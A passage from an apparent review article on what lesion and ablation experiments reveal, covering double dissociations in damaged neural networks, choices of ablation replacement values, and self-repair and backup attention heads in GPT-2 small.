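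This result favours traditional neuropsychology more than Plaut's does. A single large network can lose the ability to read irregular words and still read regular ones, as happened to KT, who had surface dyslexia. But these simulations did not reproduce the case of WB, who lost the ability to read new words but could still read familiar ones. WB's case therefore remains a problem for single-network theories of reading.

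### Exceptions to the rule about size

Making a network large and distributed does not always remove the double dissociation. Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, describe a network in which every unit in a group has the same influence and the group can be as large as one likes. It draws curves by repeatedly calculating

x(n+1) = λ · x(n) · (1 − x(n−1))

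and plotting each value against the next. The number λ measures the strength of feedback in the network. Below 2 the points form a spiral, and above 2 they form a loop. Suppose the network uses 1.95 to draw spirals and 2.05 to draw loops. A lesion that removes more excitatory than inhibitory connections might multiply the feedback by 0.95. The setting for loops then falls to about 1.95, and the network can only draw spirals. A lesion that multiplies the feedback by 1.05 raises the setting for spirals to about 2.05, and the network can only draw loops.

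A crossover is possible here even though both tasks depend on one quantity, because more feedback ruins the spirals. The argument against a crossover relied on the assumption that more of a resource never hurts. The example does require two settings so close to the critical value that slight damage can push either one across it. Ganis and Chater acknowledge that one such system does not show that brain-like networks in general behave this way.

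Word frequency provides a more realistic exception. In 1993 Virginia Marchman trained a network with 45 hidden units to produce English past tenses and reported that damage hurt regular verbs more than irregular ones, the opposite of what Bullinaria and Chater found. But she had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as the regular ones. Frequent practice protects an item from damage in the same way regularity does, and Bullinaria argues that Marchman mistook an effect of frequency for one of regularity. He reproduced the reversal in a network with 100 hidden units by making some irregular items 20 times as frequent as some regular ones.

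Bullinaria then varied the ratio and found a case that qualifies his earlier conclusion. When irregular items were about 30 times as frequent as regular ones, light damage removed mostly regular items and heavy damage removed mostly irregular ones. The balance shifted at different rates depending on whether he removed hidden units or connections. He obtained a strong crossover in a fully distributed network by choosing the kind and amount of damage.

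He asks whether this is too contrived to happen in real life, since it needs a careful balance between two factors. English may provide some of that balance, because rare irregular verbs tend to become regular or disappear, leaving mostly common ones. But nobody knows how often the balance is close enough in a real speaker to produce a crossover. Patients' scores on regular and irregular words are hard to interpret unless researchers have matched the words for frequency.

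### How much depends on the word "module"

Bullinaria accepts Plaut's simulation and objects mainly to the phrase "without modularity". The input connections and the clean-up connections contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so damaging them unsurprisingly has opposite effects. Whether such parts count as modules depends on the definition. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defines modules as innate, hard-wired and closed to information from elsewhere in the mind, while Max Coltheart's definition requires none of these properties. Bullinaria suggests that modellers describe their networks without using the word "module".

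Part of the dispute is about what "module" means. If a module is any part that matters more to one task than to another, Plaut's network has modules and the traditional inference succeeds. But the inference then shows little more than that damage in different places had different effects, and neuropsychologists usually wanted to show more. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* describes the older picture of the mind as a set of discrete components, each with its own function or type of information. The clean-up units are not a module for concrete words in that sense, because abstract words also use them, though less. A researcher who saw only the deficits and drew a diagram with a separate box for each kind of word would have misdescribed the network under either definition.

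### The tails of a bell curve

Double dissociations can also arise because lesions of the same size vary in their effects. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, trained a network with 200 hidden units on 2,280 plurals and 946 past tenses. They then made 1,065 damaged copies of the trained network, each missing a random 3% of its connections, and expressed every score as a percentage of the intact network's score.

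Most lesions caused moderate impairment, a few caused very little and a few were devastating, so the scores formed a skewed bell curve. Scores on different kinds of word were only partly correlated, so some lesions spared regular verbs and badly impaired irregular nouns, while others did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett compare this to what a neurologist sees in an emergency ward. Most head injuries produce an unremarkable mixture of problems, and the patients who get into journals are the rare ones at the edges of the distribution. Two such patients may form a double dissociation even if they differ only in which connections they happened to lose.

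Small word classes exaggerate some of the scatter. The training set had only 26 irregular nouns, and the intact network got 20 of them right, so each of those 20 accounted for five percentage points of its score. The comparison between regular and irregular verbs matters most to the debate about rules, but it supported the argument least, because few lesions left irregular verbs much better off than regular ones. Juola and Plunkett don't count how often opposite pairs occurred, which a Bayesian would need to know to judge how surprising a double dissociation is in a single system.

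Plaut had raised a similar concern about studies of individual patients, because equal amounts of damage to his network had varying effects. In *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network*, Malharin and Magnuson (2023) note that random damage to either of Plaut's pathways could produce either deficit. They repeated the experiment in a simpler network that maps the sounds of words directly onto a fully interconnected set of meaning units. They trained ten copies on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words and randomly cut between 10% and 80% of the connections. Cutting connections between sound and meaning produced double dissociations at every level of severity. Cutting connections among the meaning units harmed only concrete words, which fits Plaut and Shallice's explanation that concrete words depend more on clean-up.

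Chance is a poor explanation for a double dissociation between two patients if others with damage in the same places consistently show the same pattern, because chance should often produce the opposite one. Teuber's requirement of two distinct lesion sites would therefore guard against many chance dissociations, provided that researchers examined several patients for each site. It would not have prevented researchers from misreading the average results of Plaut's network, where damage to the two sites had reliably different effects.

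### When the training items cause the deficit

Even a consistent deficit may reflect what a network learned more than how it is built. Herpes simplex encephalitis, a brain infection, often leaves patients worse at naming living things than man-made objects. Semantic dementia, a progressive brain disease, usually affects both about equally. In 2007 Matthew Lambon Ralph and colleagues proposed that the two illnesses damage the same system in different ways. In their network, a central hub linked names, visual features and verbal descriptions. Cutting connections impaired the naming of animals and man-made objects about equally, as in semantic dementia, while adding random noise to the weights impaired the naming of animals more, as in encephalitis.

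In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) tried to reproduce this with two sets of 48 items. One set came with a published version of the model, and they generated the other from a template in the model's original description. Lambon Ralph and colleagues had used neither set. Guest and colleagues trained 20 networks on each set and damaged every network ten times at each level of severity.

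| Damage | Published set | Set from the template |
|---|---|---|
| Connections cut | No clear difference | Artefacts worse |
| Noise added to weights | Animals worse | Animals worse, by less |
| Hub units removed | Animals slightly worse | Artefacts slightly worse |
| All weights reduced | Animals worse | Artefacts worse |

The published set reproduced the original findings, but the other set did not. When Guest and colleagues generated 19 more sets from the template, the results for cut connections and noise generally held, but those for removed units and reduced weights were less clear.

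They traced the discrepancy to the number of features each animal had, about 42 in the published set and 36 in the other. The artefacts differed by only one or two features between the sets. Animals have more features than artefacts and resemble one another more. Guest and colleagues conclude that these properties have opposite effects on how well an item survives cut connections. In the published set the effects happened to cancel out, so the damage looked general. When they gave the animals in the other set more features, the network behaved as it had with the published set.

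The networks trained on the template set also showed a small double dissociation. Cutting connections hurt performance more on artefacts, and adding noise hurt it more on animals, although both kinds of damage were spread across the same connections. A neuropsychologist who assumed that opposite deficits come from different parts of a system would have looked for two separate parts, which these networks didn't have. The failed replication doesn't refute Lambon Ralph and colleagues' simulation, but it means their explanation depends on facts about the training items, which researchers would have to check against what people know about animals and tools.

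### Real modules that lesions fail to reveal

The inference can also go wrong when a system does have modules. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, analysed a flip-flop, a simple circuit that stores one bit in a computer's memory. They described its behaviour as two tasks. In repetition, the circuit passes on each "a" or "b" as it arrives. In rehearsal, it keeps producing the last letter it received and ignores new ones. They worked out the effects of 30 lesions, which included cutting each wire and breaking each logic gate, some of them in four different ways. Five lesions abolished only repetition, nine only rehearsal, and 16 both.

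The circuit has two modules. One admits or blocks the input, the other stores a letter, and both repetition and rehearsal use both modules. The double dissociation naturally suggests a different division, with one module for repetition, another for rehearsal and some shared machinery, so it counts as evidence against the real one. Chater and Ganis blame the assumption that damage simply leaves a module with less capacity. A broken gate may be stuck on, stuck off, or passing along one of its inputs unchanged, and these faults can affect the two tasks very differently even when they are equally severe.

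A network with real modules may also show no dissociation at all. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units, with 100 dedicated to long multiplication and another 100 to long division. If a lesion removes 40 units at random, the chance that it spares the division module completely is about 1 in 200,000. Nearly every lesion of that size would damage both skills, so a researcher would find no sign of the modules. A dissociation is much more likely if units with the same function lie close together, as neurons often do, because a local injury can then hit one group and miss the other. The absence of a double dissociation is therefore weak evidence against modules when the damage is scattered.

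Dividing a network into physically separate parts also does not ensure that each part takes on its own job. In 2025 Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman studied small networks whose units formed separate groups, with few connections between the groups. They found that the groups specialised only when the features of the task could be meaningfully separated, and were more likely to specialise when the network had few resources to spare. Specialisation also changed over time as information flowed between the groups, so a group's function could depend on when the researchers measured it.

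## What does switching off part of a network measure?

A deficit depends on how a part is damaged as well as on which part it is. Guest and colleagues got opposite deficits by cutting connections in one case and adding noise to the same connections in the other. Similarly, researchers who ablate a component of a trained network have to choose a value to replace its output, because the later layers still need an input. Their choice can change the measured effect severalfold.

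### What to put in the gap

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the effect of an ablation as a change in expected loss:

effect = average loss with the component's output replaced − average loss of the intact model

The loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse, and the average covers a chosen set of inputs. Let a(x) be the component's normal output on input x, and let x′ be another input drawn at random from the same set. The common methods differ only in what they substitute for a(x).

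| Method | Replacement for a(x) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How well does the rest work if the component adds nothing at all? |
| Mean | E[a(x′)], the average output | How well does it work if the component keeps its usual level but stops responding to the input? |
| Resample | a(x′) | How well does it work if the component responds to the wrong input? |
| Optimal | a*, the constant that gives the lowest average loss | How well could it work without any information from the component about this input? |

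Many researchers also use counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on a matched input that differs only in the relevant detail, such as the same sentence with different names. This comes closer to removing one piece of information, but researchers have to construct matched pairs for every new task, and the method doesn't remove information that the two inputs share.

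The result also depends on the set of inputs. Suppose every prompt is in French and one attention head only signals that the text is French. Its output is the same on every prompt, so replacing it with its mean changes nothing and the head appears useless. Zero ablation would reveal the head's role. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes a head's output as an average plus a variation around it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The paper's experiments used zero ablation because the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

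The measured effect of switching off part of a network also depends on the choice of loss or score. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) zeroed random weights in models that find and name objects in photographs. Zeroing 30% of certain attention weights in a single block of one model made it up to 1.3 points better at naming objects but generally worse at locating them.

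### One unit, three answers

A small example shows how far the methods can disagree. A network sorts pictures into cats and dogs, which are equally common, and its last step uses a single unit with activity a:

score = 2a − 6

A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". The unit's activity is 4 for cats and 2 for dogs, so the scores are +2 and −2 and the network is always right. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score for cats and minus the score for dogs. Here m is always 2, which gives a loss of 0.13.

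| Replacement | Activity | Score | Loss on cats | Loss on dogs | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 | 6.00 | 0.00 | 2.88 |
| Resample | 4 or 2 | +2 or −2 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 3 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

All three replacements remove the information the network needs to tell a cat from a dog, but their results differ because they put different values in its place. Training set the −6 to cancel the contribution of the unit's average activity, which is 3. Zero ablation removes that average too, so nothing offsets the −6. The resulting score is three times as extreme as any the network produced in training, and the network confidently calls every cat a dog. Resampling produces only scores that also occurred in training, but half of them belong to the wrong animal.

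Li and Janson call these two sources of damage "deletion", the loss of information about the input, and "spoofing", the insertion of misleading information. In the example, deletion accounts for 0.57. Spoofing adds 0.43 under resampling and 2.31 under zero ablation.

The optimal constant here is 3, the same as the mean, but only because the classes are equally common. If nine pictures in ten were cats, the mean would be 3.8 and the optimal constant about 4.1. The unit never takes that value, so optimal ablation does not guarantee a normal state. But no other replacement that ignores the input can raise the loss by less. Any such replacement is either a constant or a random mixture of constants, and the loss of a mixture is the average of its members' losses, which cannot be lower than the lowest of them. In the example, resampling mixes 4 and 2, each of which raises the loss by 1.00 when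 used alone.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which Mary gives something to John and the model has to supply John's name. For the median component, the effect of optimal ablation was 33% of the effect of mean ablation, 18% of the effect of resampling and 11% of the effect of zero ablation. By this measure, at least two-thirds of the effect that the standard methods recorded for a typical component came from the replacement, not from the missing information. This is a serious problem for measuring what information a component carries. It matters less for testing whether the model can do without the component, because supplying a constant may be part of what the component does.

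Fixing a unit's output at its mean can do more damage than fixing it at zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found this in networks that classify small photographs. The likely reason is that these units output exactly zero whenever their input is negative, so zero is a value they normally produce and the mean may not be. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods in several language models. The deficits from the two methods correlated at 0.99 or more in five of the models, where mean activations were close to zero, but at only 0.54 in GPT-2, where they often were not.

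### States the network never met in training

Resampling can create a new combination of values, although it looks safer than the alternatives because the component produces the replacement value on some input. Suppose a layer's state consists of two numbers and all normal states lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The states (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are both normal. Replacing the second number of the first state with the second number of the other gives (0.9, 0.9), which lies 1.27 from the centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that swapping single coordinates in this setting must eventually produce states outside the circle, and reports that several kinds of intervention on real networks also produce abnormal states.

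Switching off a component may put the network in an abnormal state that activates parts that do nothing in ordinary use. The resulting deficit would be real but would reveal little about the intact model, much as the howl of Gregory's radio revealed little about what the resistor did. The risk is greatest for components with a large constant output, such as those that produce the few very large activations many language models depend on.

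The software *reward-lens* (2026) checks for this by recording how each component normally behaves and flagging any replacement more than about two standard deviations from normal. If a flagged replacement produces at least a tenth of the difference under study, the software marks the effect as probably spurious. This rule will also mislabel genuine findings, because replacing an important component should have a large effect. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) takes a more careful approach and tests such detectors on cases where the harmful interventions are known in advance.

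### A skill that survives removal but not silencing

Neuroscientists have seen the problem of the missing constant in living animals. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When they injected the motor cortex with a drug that silences neurons, the rats could no longer do it properly. Yet rats whose motor cortex had been permanently destroyed still had the skill when first tested five to ten days later. One rat that went through both procedures failed under the drug but performed as before ten days after the researchers destroyed the area. It had not practised in between, so it could not have relearned the skill.

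The same team traced the cause in zebra finches. A small area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another area, HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. When the researchers silenced Nif with a drug, adult birds began to sing within about 20 minutes, but their song resembled the babble of young birds. The same dose injected just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the disruption was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC. Birds with Nif permanently destroyed sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later.

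To find out what happened in those two days, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. Activity in HVC collapsed and then returned over hours and days, and the song recovered with it. They explain this with a simulation in which HVC is a chain of neurons that pass activity along. Without background excitation from Nif, the activity often dies out partway. Once the neurons adjust their sensitivity, it reaches the end of the chain again. The recordings come from just four birds, and the simulation shows only that this kind of adjustment could explain the recovery.

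Otchy and colleagues call an area permissive for a behaviour if the behaviour needs the area's activity but takes no essential information from it. An instructive area supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. The unit in the cat-and-dog network is both, because its average of 3 is permissive and the difference between 4 and 2 is instructive. Zero ablation removes the average and the difference, while mean ablation removes only the difference.

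Ablating part of a trained network is more like temporarily silencing a brain area with a drug than permanently lesioning it, because the rest of the network doesn't readjust afterwards. A large effect may therefore come from a permissive part, which other parts need in order to work but which doesn't itself direct the behavior. In animals, recovery after a lesion doesn't prove that the lesioned area was only permissive, because another area may have taken over its work, as *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* notes.

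### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even a perfectly clean removal can mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on the processor of an early Atari games console, a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated its 3,510 transistors, removed them one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining few hundred were needed for only one game.

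The chip's transistors belong to small circuits that do simple jobs, such as adding two binary digits, and every game is built from the same operations. A transistor can be critical for one game because that game happens to need a particular operation as it starts, and the 1,565 transistors with no effect may be essential to some other program. Two transistors that are each needed for a different game form a perfect double dissociation, from which a neuropsychologist might wrongly infer that the chip has one module for Donkey Kong and another for Space Invaders.

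A better choice of replacement would not prevent this mistake, because the measurement is correct. The problem is that each task mixes many operations. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Researchers who study language models try to do something similar with narrow tasks, such as supplying the right name, although even these may combine many steps. The analogy is limited because a chip has far less redundancy than a brain or a large network, so the chip's share of fatal lesions would not apply to them.

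### Selective units and important units

Researchers could avoid removal altogether if they could tell what a unit does from when it is active. Morcos and colleagues tested this in networks that classify images. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) / (highest class average + average for the other classes)

A unit's selectivity is 1 if it responds only to cats, 0 if it responds equally to everything, and 0.6 if its average activity is 8 for cats and 2 for everything else. The researchers silenced each unit and recorded the rise in loss. Selectivity predicted this rise poorly. The correlation was 0.095 in a network that reads handwritten digits and −0.428 in one that classifies small photographs, where silencing less selective units tended to raise the loss more. Most of the negative correlation came from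 the early layers.

Part of the explanation may be that they measured overall accuracy. Removing a unit that only one class depends on can lower overall accuracy by at most 10 percentage points when there are ten equally common classes, and by at most 0.1 points when there are a thousand. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes a later analysis by Zhou and colleagues that looked at the class hit hardest by each removal. By that measure, more selective units tended to matter more, but the correlation was weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

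Redundancy is another difficulty, because several units may have the same preference. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, cite a study that confirmed the result for single units but found signs of a mild benefit from selectivity when it removed many units together. They also raise a more basic objection to their own earlier method. Silencing a unit in a trained network tests a network that learned with that unit present, so it cannot show whether networks need selective units to learn the task.

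Researchers trained new networks with a penalty on selectivity, which is a unit's tendency to respond more to some classes than others. The networks performed well with much less selectivity, and some improved. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that selectivity matters during the first passes through the training data. A unit's preference for cats is therefore weak evidence of its importance in the finished network, and that importance doesn't reliably show what the network needed while learning.

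### When the component takes the blame for something else

An ablation can remove more than the researcher intended. *Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) studies networks that label every position in a long sequence, for example by assigning an ancestry to each stretch of a chromosome. Each layer processes a limited window of the sequence, and later blocks widen that window. To measure the value of a wide window, researchers usually delete the later blocks from a trained network and see how much accuracy falls.

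Many such networks also contain normalisation layers, which subtract an average from the activations and divide by their spread. If a layer computes the average over the whole sequence, every position receives some information about all the others, however narrow the window. When long stretches of the sequence share one ancestry, this summary supplies nearly all the context the network needs. Some of these layers are in the later blocks, so deleting those blocks also removes part of the path that carries information across the sequence.

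On simulated chromosomes, deleting the later blocks lowered accuracy by 35 points. Networks that Tian trained from the start without those blocks scored only 4 points below the full network, because they got the summary from their remaining normalisation layers. Deletion therefore overstated the blocks' contribution about eightfold, and about sixteenfold on real human chromosomes. When Tian normalised each position separately and changed nothing else, the two estimates differed by a factor of only 1.2.

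Transformers normalise each position separately, so this error does not affect ordinary language models. Similar errors are still possible wherever a component carries something that the rest of the network shares.

A component may also appear important because any disturbance at its position would do harm. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, devised a control for this. Mean ablation shifts the residual stream by the difference between a block's average output and its actual output. Their control instead applies a shift of the same size at the same place, with its numbers shuffled so that it no longer corresponds to what the block computed. If the shuffled shift does as much harm as the real one, the harm is weak evidence about the block's content.

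In MambaVision, a family of image classifiers, the real and shuffled ablations did almost equal harm. Averaged over the blocks of the smallest model, the data were compatible with a difference in accuracy between −0.04 and +0.02 percentage points. Ablating a single block in these models lowered accuracy by 0.34 points or less on average, which left little room for a difference. In DeiT-Small, a standard vision transformer, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one, so the test can detect when a block's content matters.

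### Finding a fact and changing it

If ablation and patching locate a piece of knowledge, that location might seem the best place to change it. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, a method for finding where a model recalls facts. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and added random noise to the representation of "Eiffel Tower", which made "Paris" less likely. Then they restored the original activations of a few layers at a time and measured how far the probability of "Paris" recovered. Other researchers checked their own findings by editing the components they had located and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed.

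Peter Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the layers where tracing located a fact did not predict which layers were best to edit, and that edits could work better elsewhere. A successful edit at the located layer shows that editing there is possible, but not that other layers would have worked less well or that stronger localisation makes edits more successful.

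Tracing and editing measure different things, which makes the result less surprising. Tracing finds activations that carry the answer in the unedited model, while editing identifies weights that can be changed to produce a new answer. Since all layers add to the residual stream, an edit to one layer may add enough signal for "Rome" to outweigh the signal for "Paris" from another. The result does not show that the tracing was wrong about the unedited model, but it means that successful edits, a popular way of confirming tracing results, cannot confirm them.

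The map also depends on how researchers remove the subject. Li and Janson repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL, replacing the noise with an optimal constant. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word recovered 43% of the lost probability, whereas the highest figure with noise was 20%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7% to under 2%. The noise had understated the importance of some layers and overstated that of others.

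### What researchers do now

No single replacement has become standard. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the mean, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses resampling. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary but uses it, then repeats the main experiments with the mean. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses the mean first, then checks with zero. Checking one method against another is reasonable, and it shows where the choice matters most.

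When researchers remove only a few components, the choice of replacement values usually doesn't change which tasks are most affected. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B most important for school mathematics problems cut its score by about 41% when zeros replaced their outputs and 36% when means did. Removing five random heads cut it by about 6%. The size of the effect varies more with the replacement. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the 0.1% of neurons in a Qwen model that contributed most to language tasks. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 19.6 points with counterfactual replacements, 8.5 with zeros and 6.2 with means, while accuracy on other tasks fell by less than a point with each method.

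The choice of replacement matters far more when researchers test a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a behaviour, by ablating everything outside it. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits using counterfactual replacements, then tested some of them with mean replacements. On one programming task, the circuits from two models scored 0.00, while the circuit from a third still scored 0.92. A likely reason, which the paper also suggests, is that errors from the replacement add up as more connections are removed. Showing that a circuit is sufficient under one replacement method therefore doesn't show that it is sufficient under another.

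A better replacement doesn't help if other components take over from the missing one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify such backup heads in GPT-2 small from the effects of removing heads one at a time. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the results ranged from 0.60 with zeros as the replacement to 0.75 with means.

Some errors come from replacing the wrong values, rather than from the choice of replacement. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited code that was supposed to silence single heads in GPT-2 small. The model joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The code set a head-sized slice to zero after the mixing, so it removed a bit of every head. Its importance estimates for all 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two sets of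 estimates had none of their top five heads in common.

Huang's tasks also show how measuring accuracy can create a false dissociation. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of items right on a copying task and none on an arithmetic task. Arithmetic accuracy couldn't fall any further, so ablating any head that copying relied on would appear to leave arithmetic unaffected. Huang instead measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can fall even when the model is already wrong.

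With this measure, Huang picked the five most important heads for copying on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, against 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers, so these heads clearly mattered for copying. It was less certain that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic, because random sets of five heads showed at least as large a difference between the tasks about 8% of the time, and about 27% of the time when Huang repeated the experiment with more examples. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the selected heads did pass this comparison with random sets.

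## Why can a network lose an important part and keep working?

When researchers remove an important component from a language model, the model's behaviour often changes much less than they expect. Other components partly compensate during the same run by contributing more to the right answer or suppressing it less. Because of this effect, called self-repair, a small drop in performance is weak evidence that the removed component did little.

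One explanation is that the model has backup components that take over when the main ones fail. Another is that some components always counteract the main ones, and do so less when there is less to counteract. Papers published in 2026 argue for each explanation using detailed measurements, including some on the same circuit.

### Two parts, either of which is enough

When either of two parts, A or B, is enough for a behaviour, removing one costs nothing and removing both costs everything. The interaction term measures how far the damage fails to add up:

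interaction = damage from removing both − damage from removing A − damage from removing B

The interaction between two parts is the damage from removing both, minus the damage from removing each one alone. If either part can sustain the behaviour without the other, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If the behaviour needs both parts, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A positive interaction therefore suggests redundancy, and a negative one suggests dependence.

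The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the total damage among the parts. It averages the damage from removing each part over every possible order of removal. If A is removed first, the damage is 0, and removing B then does 1 unit of damage. If B is removed first, the amounts are swapped, so each part's share is one half.

| | Either part is enough | The behaviour needs both |
|---|---|---|
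| Damage from removing A | 0 | 1 |
| Damage from removing B | 0 | 1 |
| Damage from removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |
| Shapley value of each part | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value assigns credit to redundant parts, which single ablations miss. But it is the same in both columns, so researchers need the interaction term to tell whether two parts are substitutes or partners.

Ablating parts in pairs doesn't always reveal their importance either. If any one of three parts is enough for a task, removing one or two of them doesn't hurt performance. Testing every possible set is infeasible, since the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets.

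Aaron Mueller warned in 2024 that standard methods miss important components for this reason. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), which Mueller co-wrote, relates the problem to two cases that philosophers distinguish. In overdetermination, two causes both act, and either alone would have produced the effect. In preemption, one cause produces the effect, and a backup would have produced it if the first had failed. Removing one cause at a time misses both causes in either case. In overdetermination, the remaining cause is enough to produce the effect. In preemption, the backup replaces the first cause when that is removed, and removing the backup changes nothing because it was inactive.

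Removing parts in pairs is still a large improvement over removing them singly when the redundancy involves only two parts. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built a network with known redundant pairs and known complementary pairs, then trained a predictor on the results of removing components singly and in pairs. The predictor recovered the redundant pairs well but did not reliably recover the complementary ones. In ordinary language models, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed a group of heads that help continue repeated sequences, both as a whole and in two portions. The damage from removing each portion did not add up to the damage from removing the whole group, and results were similar in six models.

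### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

Most of what researchers know about self-repair comes from one small task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the 26 heads responsible in 2023. The circuit works in three main steps:

1. Early heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
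2. Heads in the middle layers carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Three name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers measure success on this task by the margin, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This margin averages 2.57 in the intact model.

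The three name movers supply most of this margin directly, yet removing all three lowers it by only 0.28. Wang and colleagues found eight other heads whose contributions matter more once the name movers have gone, and called them backup name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compares the effects of removing the two groups:

| Heads removed | Separate effects, added up | Effect of removing them together |
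|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects. The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, a clear sign of redundancy. A random set of eleven heads shows almost none.

However, the backups account for slightly less than half of the repair. Before the removal, the name movers directly added 2.52 to the margin, the backups added 0.57, and the other 133 heads together subtracted 0.77. Afterwards, the backups added 1.68 and the other heads added 0.39. The backups' contribution rose by 1.11 and that of the other heads by 1.16. Most of the other heads' increase came from no longer subtracting from the margin.

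The other heads include two that Wang and colleagues called negative name movers, which lower the logit of the right name. The more active of the two is head 7 in layer 10, or head 10.7. Callum McDougall and colleagues showed in 2023 that it suppresses the token the model is about to predict if that token has already appeared in the text. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 suppresses it less.

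Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that how important a head appears can depend heavily on the experiment, because the head's effect depends on the rest of the model. They found that one name mover, head 9.9, was close to sufficient for the behaviour but barely necessary. They compared each sentence with a version containing three different names, which gives the model no reason to prefer "Mary". Replacing the head's output with its output on that version lowered the margin by only 0.29. When they instead ran the model on the altered version and restored the head's original output, the margin rose by 2.58.

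They also found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 in the circuit lowered it more, by 4.75. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, but push the output towards the wrong name when it isn't. Part of the damage from replacing the circuit therefore comes from heads that still work.

### Early explanations of self-repair

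In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that whole layers can compensate for each other in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from DeepMind. They named the effect after the monster that grew new heads when Hercules cut one off. They also found that late feed-forward layers tend to lower the score of the most likely token. Both findings figured in the later dispute.

Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda made the most systematic early study of self-repair in 2024. They concluded that it is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism, and they identified two contributors. The first is normalisation, in which the model divides the residual stream by its overall size just before computing the logits. Removing one component's output can shrink the stream, which makes the remaining contributions larger after the division. The second is a small number of neurons in late layers that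 counteract an earlier head, and do so less when a researcher removes that head.

Later measurements suggest that normalisation usually contributes the smaller share of the repair. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model. They removed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name, and the rest of the model restored 0.97 of the lost margin. Of that 0.97, heads that suppress the predicted token contributed 0.32, all other components 0.51, and normalisation 0.14.

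### Finding the backups

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they already suspected what the name movers did and removed them as a group. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, posted in July 2026, turns this into a general procedure. The researcher supplies a set of main components, such as the three name movers, and the method looks for heads that become important when that set is missing:

1. Remove each of the other heads from the intact model, one at a time, and record how much the model's predictions change.
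2. Remove the whole main set and treat the damaged model as the new baseline.
3. Remove each of the other heads from this damaged model, again one at a time, and record the change.
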